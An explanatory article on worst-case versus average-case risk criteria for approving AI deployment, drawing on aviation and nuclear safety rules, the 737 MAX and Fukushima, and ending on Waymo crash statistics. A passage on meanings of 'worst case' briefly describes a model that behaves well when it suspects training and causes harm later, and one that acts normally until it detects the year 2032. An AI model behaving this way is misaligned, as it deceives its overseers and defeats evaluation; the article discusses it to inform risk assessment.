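# Worst-Case and Average-Case Risk Criteria for Approving AI Deployment

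## Average risk, rare disasters and the worst case

Developers, customers and regulators use rules called risk criteria to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to put into use. Some criteria limit the average harm a system does. Others limit the chance of a disaster, or rule out certain outcomes however unlikely. The difference matters because a system can do little harm on average and still have a small chance of causing an enormous loss.

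Approving a deployment usually means approving more than a model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) treats deployment as a decision about a configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. A language model that drafts letters for a clerk can do little damage, but the same model can do a great deal if it has a tool that moves money. Testing the model alone would miss this difference.

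### What an approval criterion contains

An approval criterion consists of a quantity, a limit on that quantity, and the evidence the approver will accept that the limit is met. For example, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, the quantity is the average probability per flight hour of a given failure condition. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the working life of all aircraft of a type, then divide by the hours those aircraft will fly. For failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, the limit is on the order of one in a billion. The evidence is an analysis that justifies its assumptions and data sources, since a calculation alone is generally not enough.

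A rule that lacks one of these parts is hard to apply. "Fewer than one serious error per million requests" has a quantity and a limit, but a vendor could claim to meet it based on an expert's guess, a thousand test requests or a year of monitoring, which deserve very different degrees of trust. The quantity can also fail to measure the harm the rule is meant to limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that developers of the most capable general-purpose models mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

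A hazard is a specific way in which a system could lead to harm, such as an automated agent paying a refund into the wrong account. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk it poses is great for someone crossing in a rowboat but small for someone crossing in a liner. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. An assessor expresses this hazard as a risk by assigning it a severity, here "critical", and a likelihood, here between one in 1,000 and one in ten. "Critical" is a severity class, or band of harm, like minor, major and catastrophic, and each class has its own limit.

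Exposure is how often the system meets a situation in which a hazard can arise, for example refund requests per year. Srivastava fixes one unit, whether a request, a session, a transaction or a decision, before stating any probability. If a session contains fifty requests, one failure per million requests is about one per 20,000 sessions, so confusing the two units produces an error of a factor of fifty.

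### Three criteria and two systems

Expected loss is the average harm per use, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A limit on expected loss is an average-case criterion. Expected loss is a common definition of risk, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for AI regulation, equates AI risk with the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour.

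A tail limit caps the probability of harm above a stated severity. It requires that the chance of losing more than *s* not exceed *q*, and it does not restrict losses below *s*.

A worst-case requirement is a condition that must hold for every input or state in a declared set, however unlikely each is. One of Srivastava's examples is a server check that rejects refunds over a limit, whatever the model writes. Aircraft designers must similarly assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable the failure, and show that the result is not catastrophic. Engineers often call such requirements deterministic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries and found that all of them combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other events.

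Two imaginary payment systems show how far the criteria can diverge. System A loses $10 in one request of 1,000. System B loses $1 million in one request of 100 million. The expected loss is the same:

- System A: $10 × 1/1,000 = $0.01 per request
- System B: $1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = $0.01 per request

An approver who allows an expected loss of two cents per request will approve both. If the approver adds a tail limit, allowing at most a one-in-a-billion chance per request of losing more than $100,000, A still passes because it never loses that much, but B fails because its chance of such a loss is ten times the limit. B also fails a worst-case requirement that no request of any kind may move more than $1,000. A passes that requirement only if some mechanism enforces the ceiling, since a long record of $10 losses does not prove that a larger one is impossible.

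Kaplan and Garrick object to the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, mild one. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence. They use the list to draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. For A, the curve is a tall, narrow block, one in 1,000 high and $10 wide. For B, it is extremely low and stretches out to $1 million. Both blocks have an area of one cent, which is the expected loss. A tail limit caps the height of the curve at a chosen level of damage. The curve does not represent a worst-case requirement, because an input that nobody sends adds nothing to the curve but can still break the requirement.

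An average still limits how likely disasters can be. If the expected loss is *m*, the probability of losing *s* or more is at most *m*/*s*. With an average loss of one cent per request, at most one request in 100 million can lose a million dollars or more, and B is exactly at that limit. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), when the loss distribution has a long tail, the tail rather than the mean summarises what matters.

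### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of every other use. It gets through one use without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For B, *p* is one in 100 million, and the formula gives the following.

| Requests handled by B | Expected number of $1 million losses | Chance of at least one |
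|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

After a billion requests, A and B each have an expected total loss of $10 million. A's total will almost certainly fall within about $30,000 of that figure, while B's could easily be $7 million or $13 million. After only a million requests, B will probably look like the better product, although their expected losses are equal. A will have lost about $10,000 in a thousand small failures that its owner can see and fix, while B has a 99% chance of having lost nothing.

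Real requests differ, so each has its own probability of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of the formula, which multiplies together each request's chance of passing safely and subtracts the product from one. That version still assumes independence, which fails when there is a common cause, meaning one fault that makes several supposedly independent safeguards or copies fail together. Suppose a faulty update hits ten of B's customers at once, so that its losses always come in tens, while the rate per request stays at one in 100 million. We should then expect one such batch in a billion requests. The chance of any loss drops to about 63%, but each batch of losses costs $10 million.

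A shared cause of failure among safeguards does more harm, because it raises the failure rate itself. B might reach its failure rate of one in 100 million by starting a wrong payment in one of every million requests and relying on an automatic check that stops 99 of every 100 wrong payments. If the fault that corrupts the payment also corrupts the record that the check reads, the check stops nothing, and million-dollar losses become a hundred times more frequent. Srivastava therefore separates the probability of a failure from the probability that it gets past the safeguards, and requires testing the second under conditions where the failure has already occurred.

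The scale of use makes this pressing for AI. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the daily traffic of deployed language models at billions. Some developers test more widely; *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) allows for evaluations on millions of inputs, still far fewer than the billions that may follow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur at such volumes. A test of 1,000 requests has about one chance in 100,000 of triggering B's flaw. A shop that sends B a hundred requests a day has about one chance in 2,700 of a million-dollar loss in a year, which its owner might reasonably accept. A platform that sends a billion a day should expect ten such losses daily. The system and its failure rate per request are the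 same in both cases, so a limit on that rate doesn't limit the total risk unless it takes the number of requests into account.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst case" to mean several things, and their reasons for caution differ. The forum post *worst case thinking in ai alignment* separates some reasons that discussions of AI safety often run together. One is that an opponent is searching for the weak point. Another is a wish to avoid assumptions that may not hold. For example, a cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, without believing that this usually happens, because a scheme that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure under milder conditions. Distinguishing four meanings of "worst case" helps when deciding whether to approve a system.

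An adversary would choose the worst input, so its rarity in ordinary traffic is no protection. If B's loss follows from an odd phrase that customers type once in 100 million requests, a thief who discovers the phrase can type it every time. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for such inputs before release. What they find depends on their effort, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the possibility that users will later search with more resources than the red team had. A language model can also refuse a prompt on one attempt and give dangerous instructions on another, so a single refusal doesn't show that the prompt is safe. Jones and colleagues therefore measure a prompt by the fraction of its outputs that show the unwanted behaviour, and define the worst-query risk as the highest such probability among the prompts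 in a sample.

A system may also already be in a bad state when an ordinary request arrives. The simplest case is a latent failure, which has already happened without anyone noticing, such as a fraud alarm that stopped working last month. With AI, the bad state may be inside the model. The Alignment Research Center describes a system with harmful aims that behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training and causes harm later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No attacker is needed to trigger the change, and a search for clever prompts could miss it because it depends on the date.

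Worst plausible severity concerns how much damage a failure could do once it happens. B's failures might typically lose $1 million, but if the account it draws on holds $50 million, a bad one could lose fifty times as much. Srivastava distinguishes the expected loss, a stressed loss for a severe but plausible case, and the tail loss. An operator can often reduce severity without making the model more reliable. For example, a transfer limit of $10,000 would leave B's failure rate at one in 100 million but cut its expected loss to a hundredth of a cent.

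The last meaning is the worst hypothesis about the system that is still compatible with the evidence, so it depends on what the approver knows. Suppose a test of one million requests produces no loss. A harmless system would always produce that result, B would produce it 99% of the time, and a system ten times worse than B would produce it about 90% of the time. The test barely distinguishes them, and a cautious approver will judge the application by a bad hypothesis that the evidence has not excluded. Further tests without a loss would make the worst remaining hypothesis less bad without any change to the system. Kaplan and Garrick express this uncertainty about the system with a family of risk curves instead of one. They reserve "frequency" for how often an event occurs in repeated trials and "probability" for a person's state of knowledge about it.

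## How aircraft and nuclear regulators limit catastrophes separately

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have long had to show that a very large loss is unlikely enough, and System B poses the same difficulty for its approver. Their regulators set numerical limits on disasters separately from the limits on lesser failures. They also impose requirements that an applicant must meet no matter how good the numbers are.

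### Severity classes in aviation

An aircraft maker first asks what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked wrongly. Each answer is called a failure condition, which an AI assessor might call a hazard. Engineers assign the condition to a severity class according to its effects on the aircraft, the crew and other people. The FAA's August 2024 guidance on system design and analysis, circular AC 25.1309-1B, gives the following classes and limits.

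| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
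| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The verbal terms also have definitions based on the life of the fleet. Engineers do not expect a remote condition on any given aircraft, but it may happen several times among a number of aircraft of the type. They do not expect an extremely improbable condition on any aircraft of the type during the fleet's life.

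*System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024, added the verbal definitions to the FAA's regulations for large aircraft. The numerical ranges remain guidance in the circular, and an applicant may propose another way of complying. The ranges are also approximate, because data on how often components fail are seldom precise enough to support a finer distinction. The FAA reads "on the order of" as allowing a factor of two for remote conditions and three for the two rarer categories, so a catastrophic condition with a calculated probability of three in a billion could still pass.

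### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were drawing up standards for Concorde. According to the FAA, they reasoned in three steps:

- Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
- Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems, which gives 10^-7 per hour.
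- An aircraft was assumed to have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each could have a hundredth of that total, or 10^-9 per hour.

The Concorde standard limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions, to 10^-7. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard together, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore gave each condition an equal, fixed share of the limit, or hazard budget, in the general British requirements that followed. A hazard budget lets the team responsible for one system work without knowing the results for the others.

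Assessing each condition separately is convenient, but it means nobody has to check the total risk. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A single catastrophic condition exactly at its limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in those hours, which is about a 6% chance of it happening at all. That fits the description "not expected in the life of the fleet". With a hundred such conditions, the fleet would be expected to have six accidents. An aircraft with 300 of them would pass every individual test but have three times the original total risk. A real fleet will have a lower risk than this if most of its conditions are well below the limit.

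The number therefore comes from a 1960s accident rate and a guess about how many catastrophic conditions an aircraft has. The FAA does not present it as a target for accidents. It has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable service record, but that record is evidence for the whole method, including the fail-safe rules, and not for the number alone. A calculated probability below 10^-9 is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

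### What the average covers

To calculate an average probability per flight hour, engineers define an average flight for the aircraft type, with a typical duration and times for take-off, climb, cruise, descent and landing. They work out the probability that the failure condition arises on such a flight, counting every combination of failures and events that could produce it. If a fault can persist unnoticed from one flight to the next, the probability differs between flights, so they average it over the flights in the relevant period. They then divide the result by the average flight's duration.

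This procedure averages over aircraft, routes, weather and time since the last inspection. The failure rates are for components in mid-life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. The FAA supplies accepted probabilities for some conditions outside the aircraft. It treats ordinary icing, which the aircraft must be able to handle, as certain, and assumes that icing with unusually large droplets occurs once in 100 flight hours.

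Averaging over a whole flight could understate a danger that exists for only a few minutes. Suppose a fault would crash an aircraft only during landing and has a probability of five in a billion per flight. If the average flight lasts five hours, dividing by its duration gives one in a billion per hour, and the design appears to pass. For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, the FAA instead applies the limit to each flight, so the engineer divides by one hour whatever the flight's length. The result is five in a billion per hour, which fails even with the factor-of-three tolerance. Long flights can also need separate treatment, because a slow leak that is harmless on a flight of average length may empty a tank on a longer one.

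An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting failures per request across all traffic when only a small share of requests can move money. A million harmless questions about opening hours would lower the reported failure rate without making payments any safer.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

Early regulators took a fail-safe approach to aircraft systems, assuming a single fault and working out its effects. The FAA began to use numerical probabilities in 1982, as aircraft acquired more systems whose failure could be fatal, and it meant them to supplement engineering judgment. The older rule against catastrophic single failures still applies.

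If a bracket's breakage would bring the aircraft down, the design violates the rule even if an analysis puts the chance of breakage at one in a trillion per flight hour, a thousand times lower than the numerical limit. The applicant must add a second load path or another way for the aircraft to survive the break. A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen. Applicants may not use probabilities to argue for the exception, because that would let a numerical estimate override the rule.

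The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Without this definition, engineers could easily evade the rule by listing two fragile parts as separate components. Damage to two hydraulic lines in the same wheel bay counts as one failure if a burst tyre could cut both. To find such common causes, engineers inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, study particular outside events such as fires, bird strikes and lightning, and check whether one error in design, manufacture or maintenance could defeat several supposedly independent parts.

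The single-failure rule is useful because applicants can't rely on the assumption that failures are independent unless they can justify it. That assumption is often what makes a calculated probability very small. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 hours, for example, multiplying the probabilities suggests that they fail together once in 100 million hours. Independence would be hard to justify for copies of one AI model that check each other's work, because they share their training and may share their mistakes.

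### Failures that nobody has noticed

Redundancy protects an aircraft only while both parts work. If a backup valve jams and nobody notices, the aircraft keeps flying with one working valve, and if that one fails too, the result may be fatal. Passengers on that aircraft face a far higher risk than the fleet average, which may look tiny because few aircraft have a jammed valve at any moment. Their risk stays high on every flight until someone finds the fault.

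The FAA acknowledged in explaining its 2024 rule that its earlier regulations did not prevent certification of an aircraft with such a weakness. The new rule requires designers to eliminate, as far as practical, latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, and otherwise to shorten the time these failures can remain hidden. Designers are exempt from this requirement if the system meets its limits even when the analyst assumes the latent failure has already happened.

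The rule is stricter where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden, or latent, for more than one flight. The applicant must show that adding further fault tolerance is impractical. The combined probability of the latent failures that could pair with a given active failure may not exceed one in 1,000. Once any latent failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be remote, about 10^-5 per flight hour or less. The ordinary limit of 10^-9 still applies.

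In the simplest case, the overall probability is the chance that the hidden failure is present times the hourly chance of the second failure. The first two combinations below are the FAA's examples of ones that meet the limits, and the other three show what the separate limits exclude.

| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Hourly chance of the second failure | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
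| 1/1,000 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | Passes |
| 1/10,000 | 10^-5 | 10^-9 | Passes |
| 1/100 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | Fails: hidden failure too likely |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10^-3 | 10^-9 | Fails: too little protection left |
| 1/1,000 | 10^-5 | 10^-8 | Fails: overall probability too high |

The first four rows have the same average, so an approver who looked only at the product could not tell them apart. Yet in the fourth row, an aircraft with the hidden failure would face a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each flight hour.

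Inspection is one way to meet the limit on latency. The chance that a hidden failure is present by the end of an inspection interval is roughly its hourly rate multiplied by the length of the interval. One component in the FAA's worked example fails four times per million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, so the chance is four in 1,000, which exceeds the limit. Checking it every 250 hours would lower the chance to one in 1,000, which meets the limit. The FAA accepts periodic checks only where reliable automatic monitoring is impractical.

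The same reasoning applies to System B's automatic check for wrong payments. If the check can fail without anyone noticing, its owner needs to know how long a failure could last as well as how many wrong payments the check catches when it works.

### Errors in the design itself

Failure rates describe how often parts break. They are poorly suited to design errors, such as a program that mishandles an unusual combination of inputs, because these can cause harm even when every part works as designed. Such an error is present in every copy from the first day. Engineers once found most of these errors by testing a system exhaustively, which is still possible for simple equipment. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

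Development assurance fills this gap through planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Developers write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished system meets them. The required rigour depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. DO-178, the industry standard for aircraft software that the FAA recognises, applies its strictest level to software whose failure could be catastrophic. At that level, tests must show that each condition in every decision in the program can change that decision's outcome by itself.

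This evidence describes how people built the system and yields no failure rate. The FAA reserves its probability figures for hazards that are "statistically controllable". A safety case for a modern aircraft therefore has no failure rate for the software that controls so much of it. This could be seen as a central gap, but filling it would mean inventing a number. Directly demonstrating a rate of 10^-9 per hour would take billions of hours of testing, so a number for software would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever supplied it.

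Machine learning makes development assurance harder to apply. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that engineers use data to specify what a learned component should do. This specification is always incomplete because no data set covers every possible combination of inputs. Current formal methods also do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. An applicant with an AI system therefore loses much of the development assurance that aviation relies on when testing is not enough.

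When the FAA tells applicants to consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, it excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Boeing asked for clarification about collisions during the 2024 rulemaking, and the FAA replied that intentional collisions fall outside the definition. Separate industry standards deal with the security of aircraft systems. Aviation's limit of one in a billion therefore covers only failures that nobody is trying to cause, and a developer who applied it to a public chatbot would leave out the users most likely to break the system.

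### The Boeing 737 MAX

The severity class determines the probability limit, whether the single-failure rule applies, how deep the analysis must go, and how rigorous development assurance must be. A classification error therefore weakens all of these protections at once, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

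Boeing classified the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, examined that decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed, as FAA guidance permitted, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In simulator tests with pilots, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a bad reading, including a vibrating control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.

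Indonesia's final accident report, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that Boeing also raised the limit on each MCAS movement during development from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, well beyond what the original safety assessment had specified. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after revising MCAS in 2016 and left its classification unchanged.

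On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They switched off the electric stabilizer controls, saw the problem return when they switched them back on, and then switched them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right, killing 157 people. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on all three flights and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

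On the current scale, a major condition may occur up to ten times per million flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. That rate is tolerable for an event that pilots handle routinely, but not for one that some crews do not survive. Classifying the failure as major also reduced scrutiny. According to findings reproduced by AirInsight, Boeing did not have to trace the failure's causes and effects with the two more rigorous methods required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. If the failure had been classified as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have broken the single-failure rule, however reliable the sensor was. FAA (2021) reviewed the changes needed before the MAX could return to service, and listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

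Boeing had listed the hazard from the start, but underrated its severity because of a mistaken assumption about how crews would respond. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error, and still lets applicants assume a correct response if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. Its 2024 circular adds that applicants should verify that crews will recognise the warning, and should consider the effects if they act late or not at all. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it rates a dangerous output as minor because it expects a human reviewer to catch it. That rating is only as reliable as the evidence that reviewers catch such outputs under realistic conditions, with other alarms competing for their attention.

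### Design-basis accidents in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators reach a similar combination of rules from a different starting point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a reactor to withstand a set of postulated accidents, called design-basis accidents, without losing the systems needed to protect the public. The analysis assumes each accident happens, so its probability does not affect whether the plant passes.

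The best-known example for a water-cooled reactor is a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. Water escapes, and the fuel keeps producing heat even after the nuclear reaction stops. Under the NRC's long-standing rule on emergency cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, the cooling system must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 degrees Celsius. An operator can't satisfy that rule by showing that such pipes rarely break.

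Under the single-failure criterion in the NRC's General Design Criteria, the emergency cooling system must still work during the accident if one of its components fails. It must do so whether power comes only from the plant's own generators or only from the outside grid. As in aviation, several failures that result from one occurrence count as a single failure. Unlike an aircraft designer, who must show that a single failure does not cause a catastrophe, a reactor designer must show that the plant can cope with a serious accident and a single failure together.

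In the terms used for AI, this is a worst-case requirement over a declared set of accidents. A designer can check it case by case without estimating how often anything happens, but it gives no information about accidents outside the set, including those that begin mildly and become serious through several failures. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, even though the leak was much smaller than the pipe break the plant was designed to survive.

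### Core-damage and large-release frequencies

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to cover such combinations. They start with an event that could upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. Suppose the event happens once in 100 years, the first safety system then fails once in 1,000 times, and its backup fails once in 100 of those cases. The sequence has a frequency of 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in ten million per year. Engineers add the frequencies of all sequences that end with badly overheated fuel to get the core-damage frequency. They then estimate how often the containment building would also fail and let a large amount of radioactive material escape.

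The benchmarks for these frequencies support a broader goal for public risk. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the NRC said that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death from other causes, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of death from cancer. Because the health consequences are difficult to calculate, NRC staff use simpler benchmarks per reactor-year: one in 10,000 for core damage, one in a million for a large release from a new reactor design, and one in 100,000 for a large early release from an existing plant, meaning one that happens before people nearby can get away. Regulators in some countries go further and set limits that vary with the number of deaths.

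The core-damage frequency is a total over every accident sequence in the analysis, whereas aviation's 10^-9 applies to each failure condition separately. A nuclear operator therefore cannot meet the benchmark by dividing a risk into many small entries. However, the total leaves out any sequence the analyst did not think of, even an important one. The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately, so a hundred reactors exactly at the benchmark would together average about one core-damage accident per century.

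The NRC treats these figures as benchmarks for decisions, not as legal limits on each plant. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how it uses them when an operator asks to change an approved plant. An increase in core-damage frequency below one in a million per year counts as very small. The NRC may consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total frequency stays below one in 10,000 per year. Even when the increase is small enough, the operator must also comply with existing regulations, preserve several independent layers of protection and keep adequate safety margins.

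The NRC has been revising this system for new kinds of reactor, some of which have no solid core that could melt in the usual sense. In October 2024 it published proposed rules, known as Part 53, under a law that requires a final version by the end of 2027. Under the proposal, risk assessment would play a larger part in choosing which accidents to analyse, and applicants would propose a measure of the plant's overall risk suited to their design. The proposal retains design-basis accidents, which the plant must be able to handle using only its safety-related equipment. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations as a whole within 18 months, so the details of the older rules may also change.

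### Fukushima Daiichi

A worst-case requirement protects only against the worst case someone has specified. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, its designers assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that reached the region after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. Later reassessments raised the figure to about 6 metres. In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that a large earthquake off that part of the coast could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company treated the result as provisional, asked for further study and did not build defences against such a wave.

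The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. It disabled generators, switchboards and some of the batteries. Only one diesel generator on the site, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Without adequate cooling, the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

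The plant had spare generators, but many of them and much of their electrical equipment were in low-lying rooms that the same wave could reach. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have given a low probability of losing them all, but the tsunami was a common cause of failure, which the analysis left out because the declared wave height was too low. Japanese guidance added to the problem by letting designers ignore a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the assumption that workers would soon restore the grid or the generators.

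Raising the assumed wave height corrects one error but leaves the plant exposed to other events that its design doesn't account for. The NRC's response in the United States included a 2019 rule, 10 CFR 50.155, that requires operators to have ways to keep the fuel cool after an extreme natural event, assuming that the plant has lost all alternating-current power. Because the rule starts from the damaged state of the plant rather than a predicted flood height, it covers causes that the designers failed to predict, provided that the emergency equipment itself survives.

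### What the two sectors share

Both sectors use a probability limit and a worst-case requirement because each covers a weakness of the other. The single-failure rules do not depend on doubtful failure rates, but they do little to address several independent failures occurring together. Probability calculations include these combinations, though the results depend on the failure rates used and on the assumption that failures are independent. An approver who kept only one of these criteria would need a reason to believe that its weakness did not matter for the system under review.

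The accidents also showed that safety calculations depend on judgments made beforehand, such as how pilots would respond in the MAX and how high the sea could rise at Fukushima. Engineers could do the later arithmetic correctly and still approve an unsafe design because those judgments were wrong. Contradicting evidence was available to TEPCO before the accident, and Boeing could have obtained it by simulating the faulty sensor. This suggests that reviewers should examine the severity class and the declared set before checking the calculations in detail, and should revisit both the class and the set when the design or the evidence changes.

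The two sectors treat deliberate attack differently. Aviation regulators exclude it from the probability limits described here. The NRC specifies a "design-basis threat", which sets out the number, weapons and skills of the attackers a plant's security force must be able to defeat, and these attackers may have help from an insider. The nuclear approach is better suited to AI systems whose users may be hostile, because it doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks will happen. But as with the assumed tsunami, a real attacker may exceed what the regulator assumed.

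Neither sector's method transfers fully to AI. Engineers design most parts of aircraft and reactors individually and can analyse them one at a time, but a large AI model's behaviour emerges from training that its developers only partly understand. Touzet and colleagues argue that this opacity hinders firm guarantees, and call for research into AI components whose safety developers can prove. Until such components exist, this kind of requirement is easiest to apply to the parts of an AI system around the model, such as a payment limit that ordinary software enforces.

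## How driverless cars are approved

Developers and regulators of driverless cars already judge an AI system by both its average record and particular dangerous behaviours. The best-documented example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own products, so Waymo's managers decide whether new driving software is ready. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. California also issues permits, which it can restrict. In Europe, regulators must approve an automated vehicle before it enters the market (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*).

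### Positive risk balance

A driverless car has a positive risk balance if it does less harm on average than human drivers would. This criterion uses human drivers' performance to set a limit on expected loss. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) notes that developers usually compare death rates, but recommends comparing major and minor injuries too. A German government ethics commission proposed the risk balance criterion in 2017, alongside other restrictions such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says the industry usually singles out the risk balance and omits the other restrictions.

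The result of comparing a driverless car with human drivers depends on which drivers the developer chooses. Under United Nations and European Union rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than it would be with a competent and careful driver. This standard is stricter than the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures for human drivers come from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault. The intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses,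 to the crash counts implied by its figures.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 82% |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even at the top of the interval, Waymo's rate is about 85% below the human one. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but that difference is too small to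 rule out chance.

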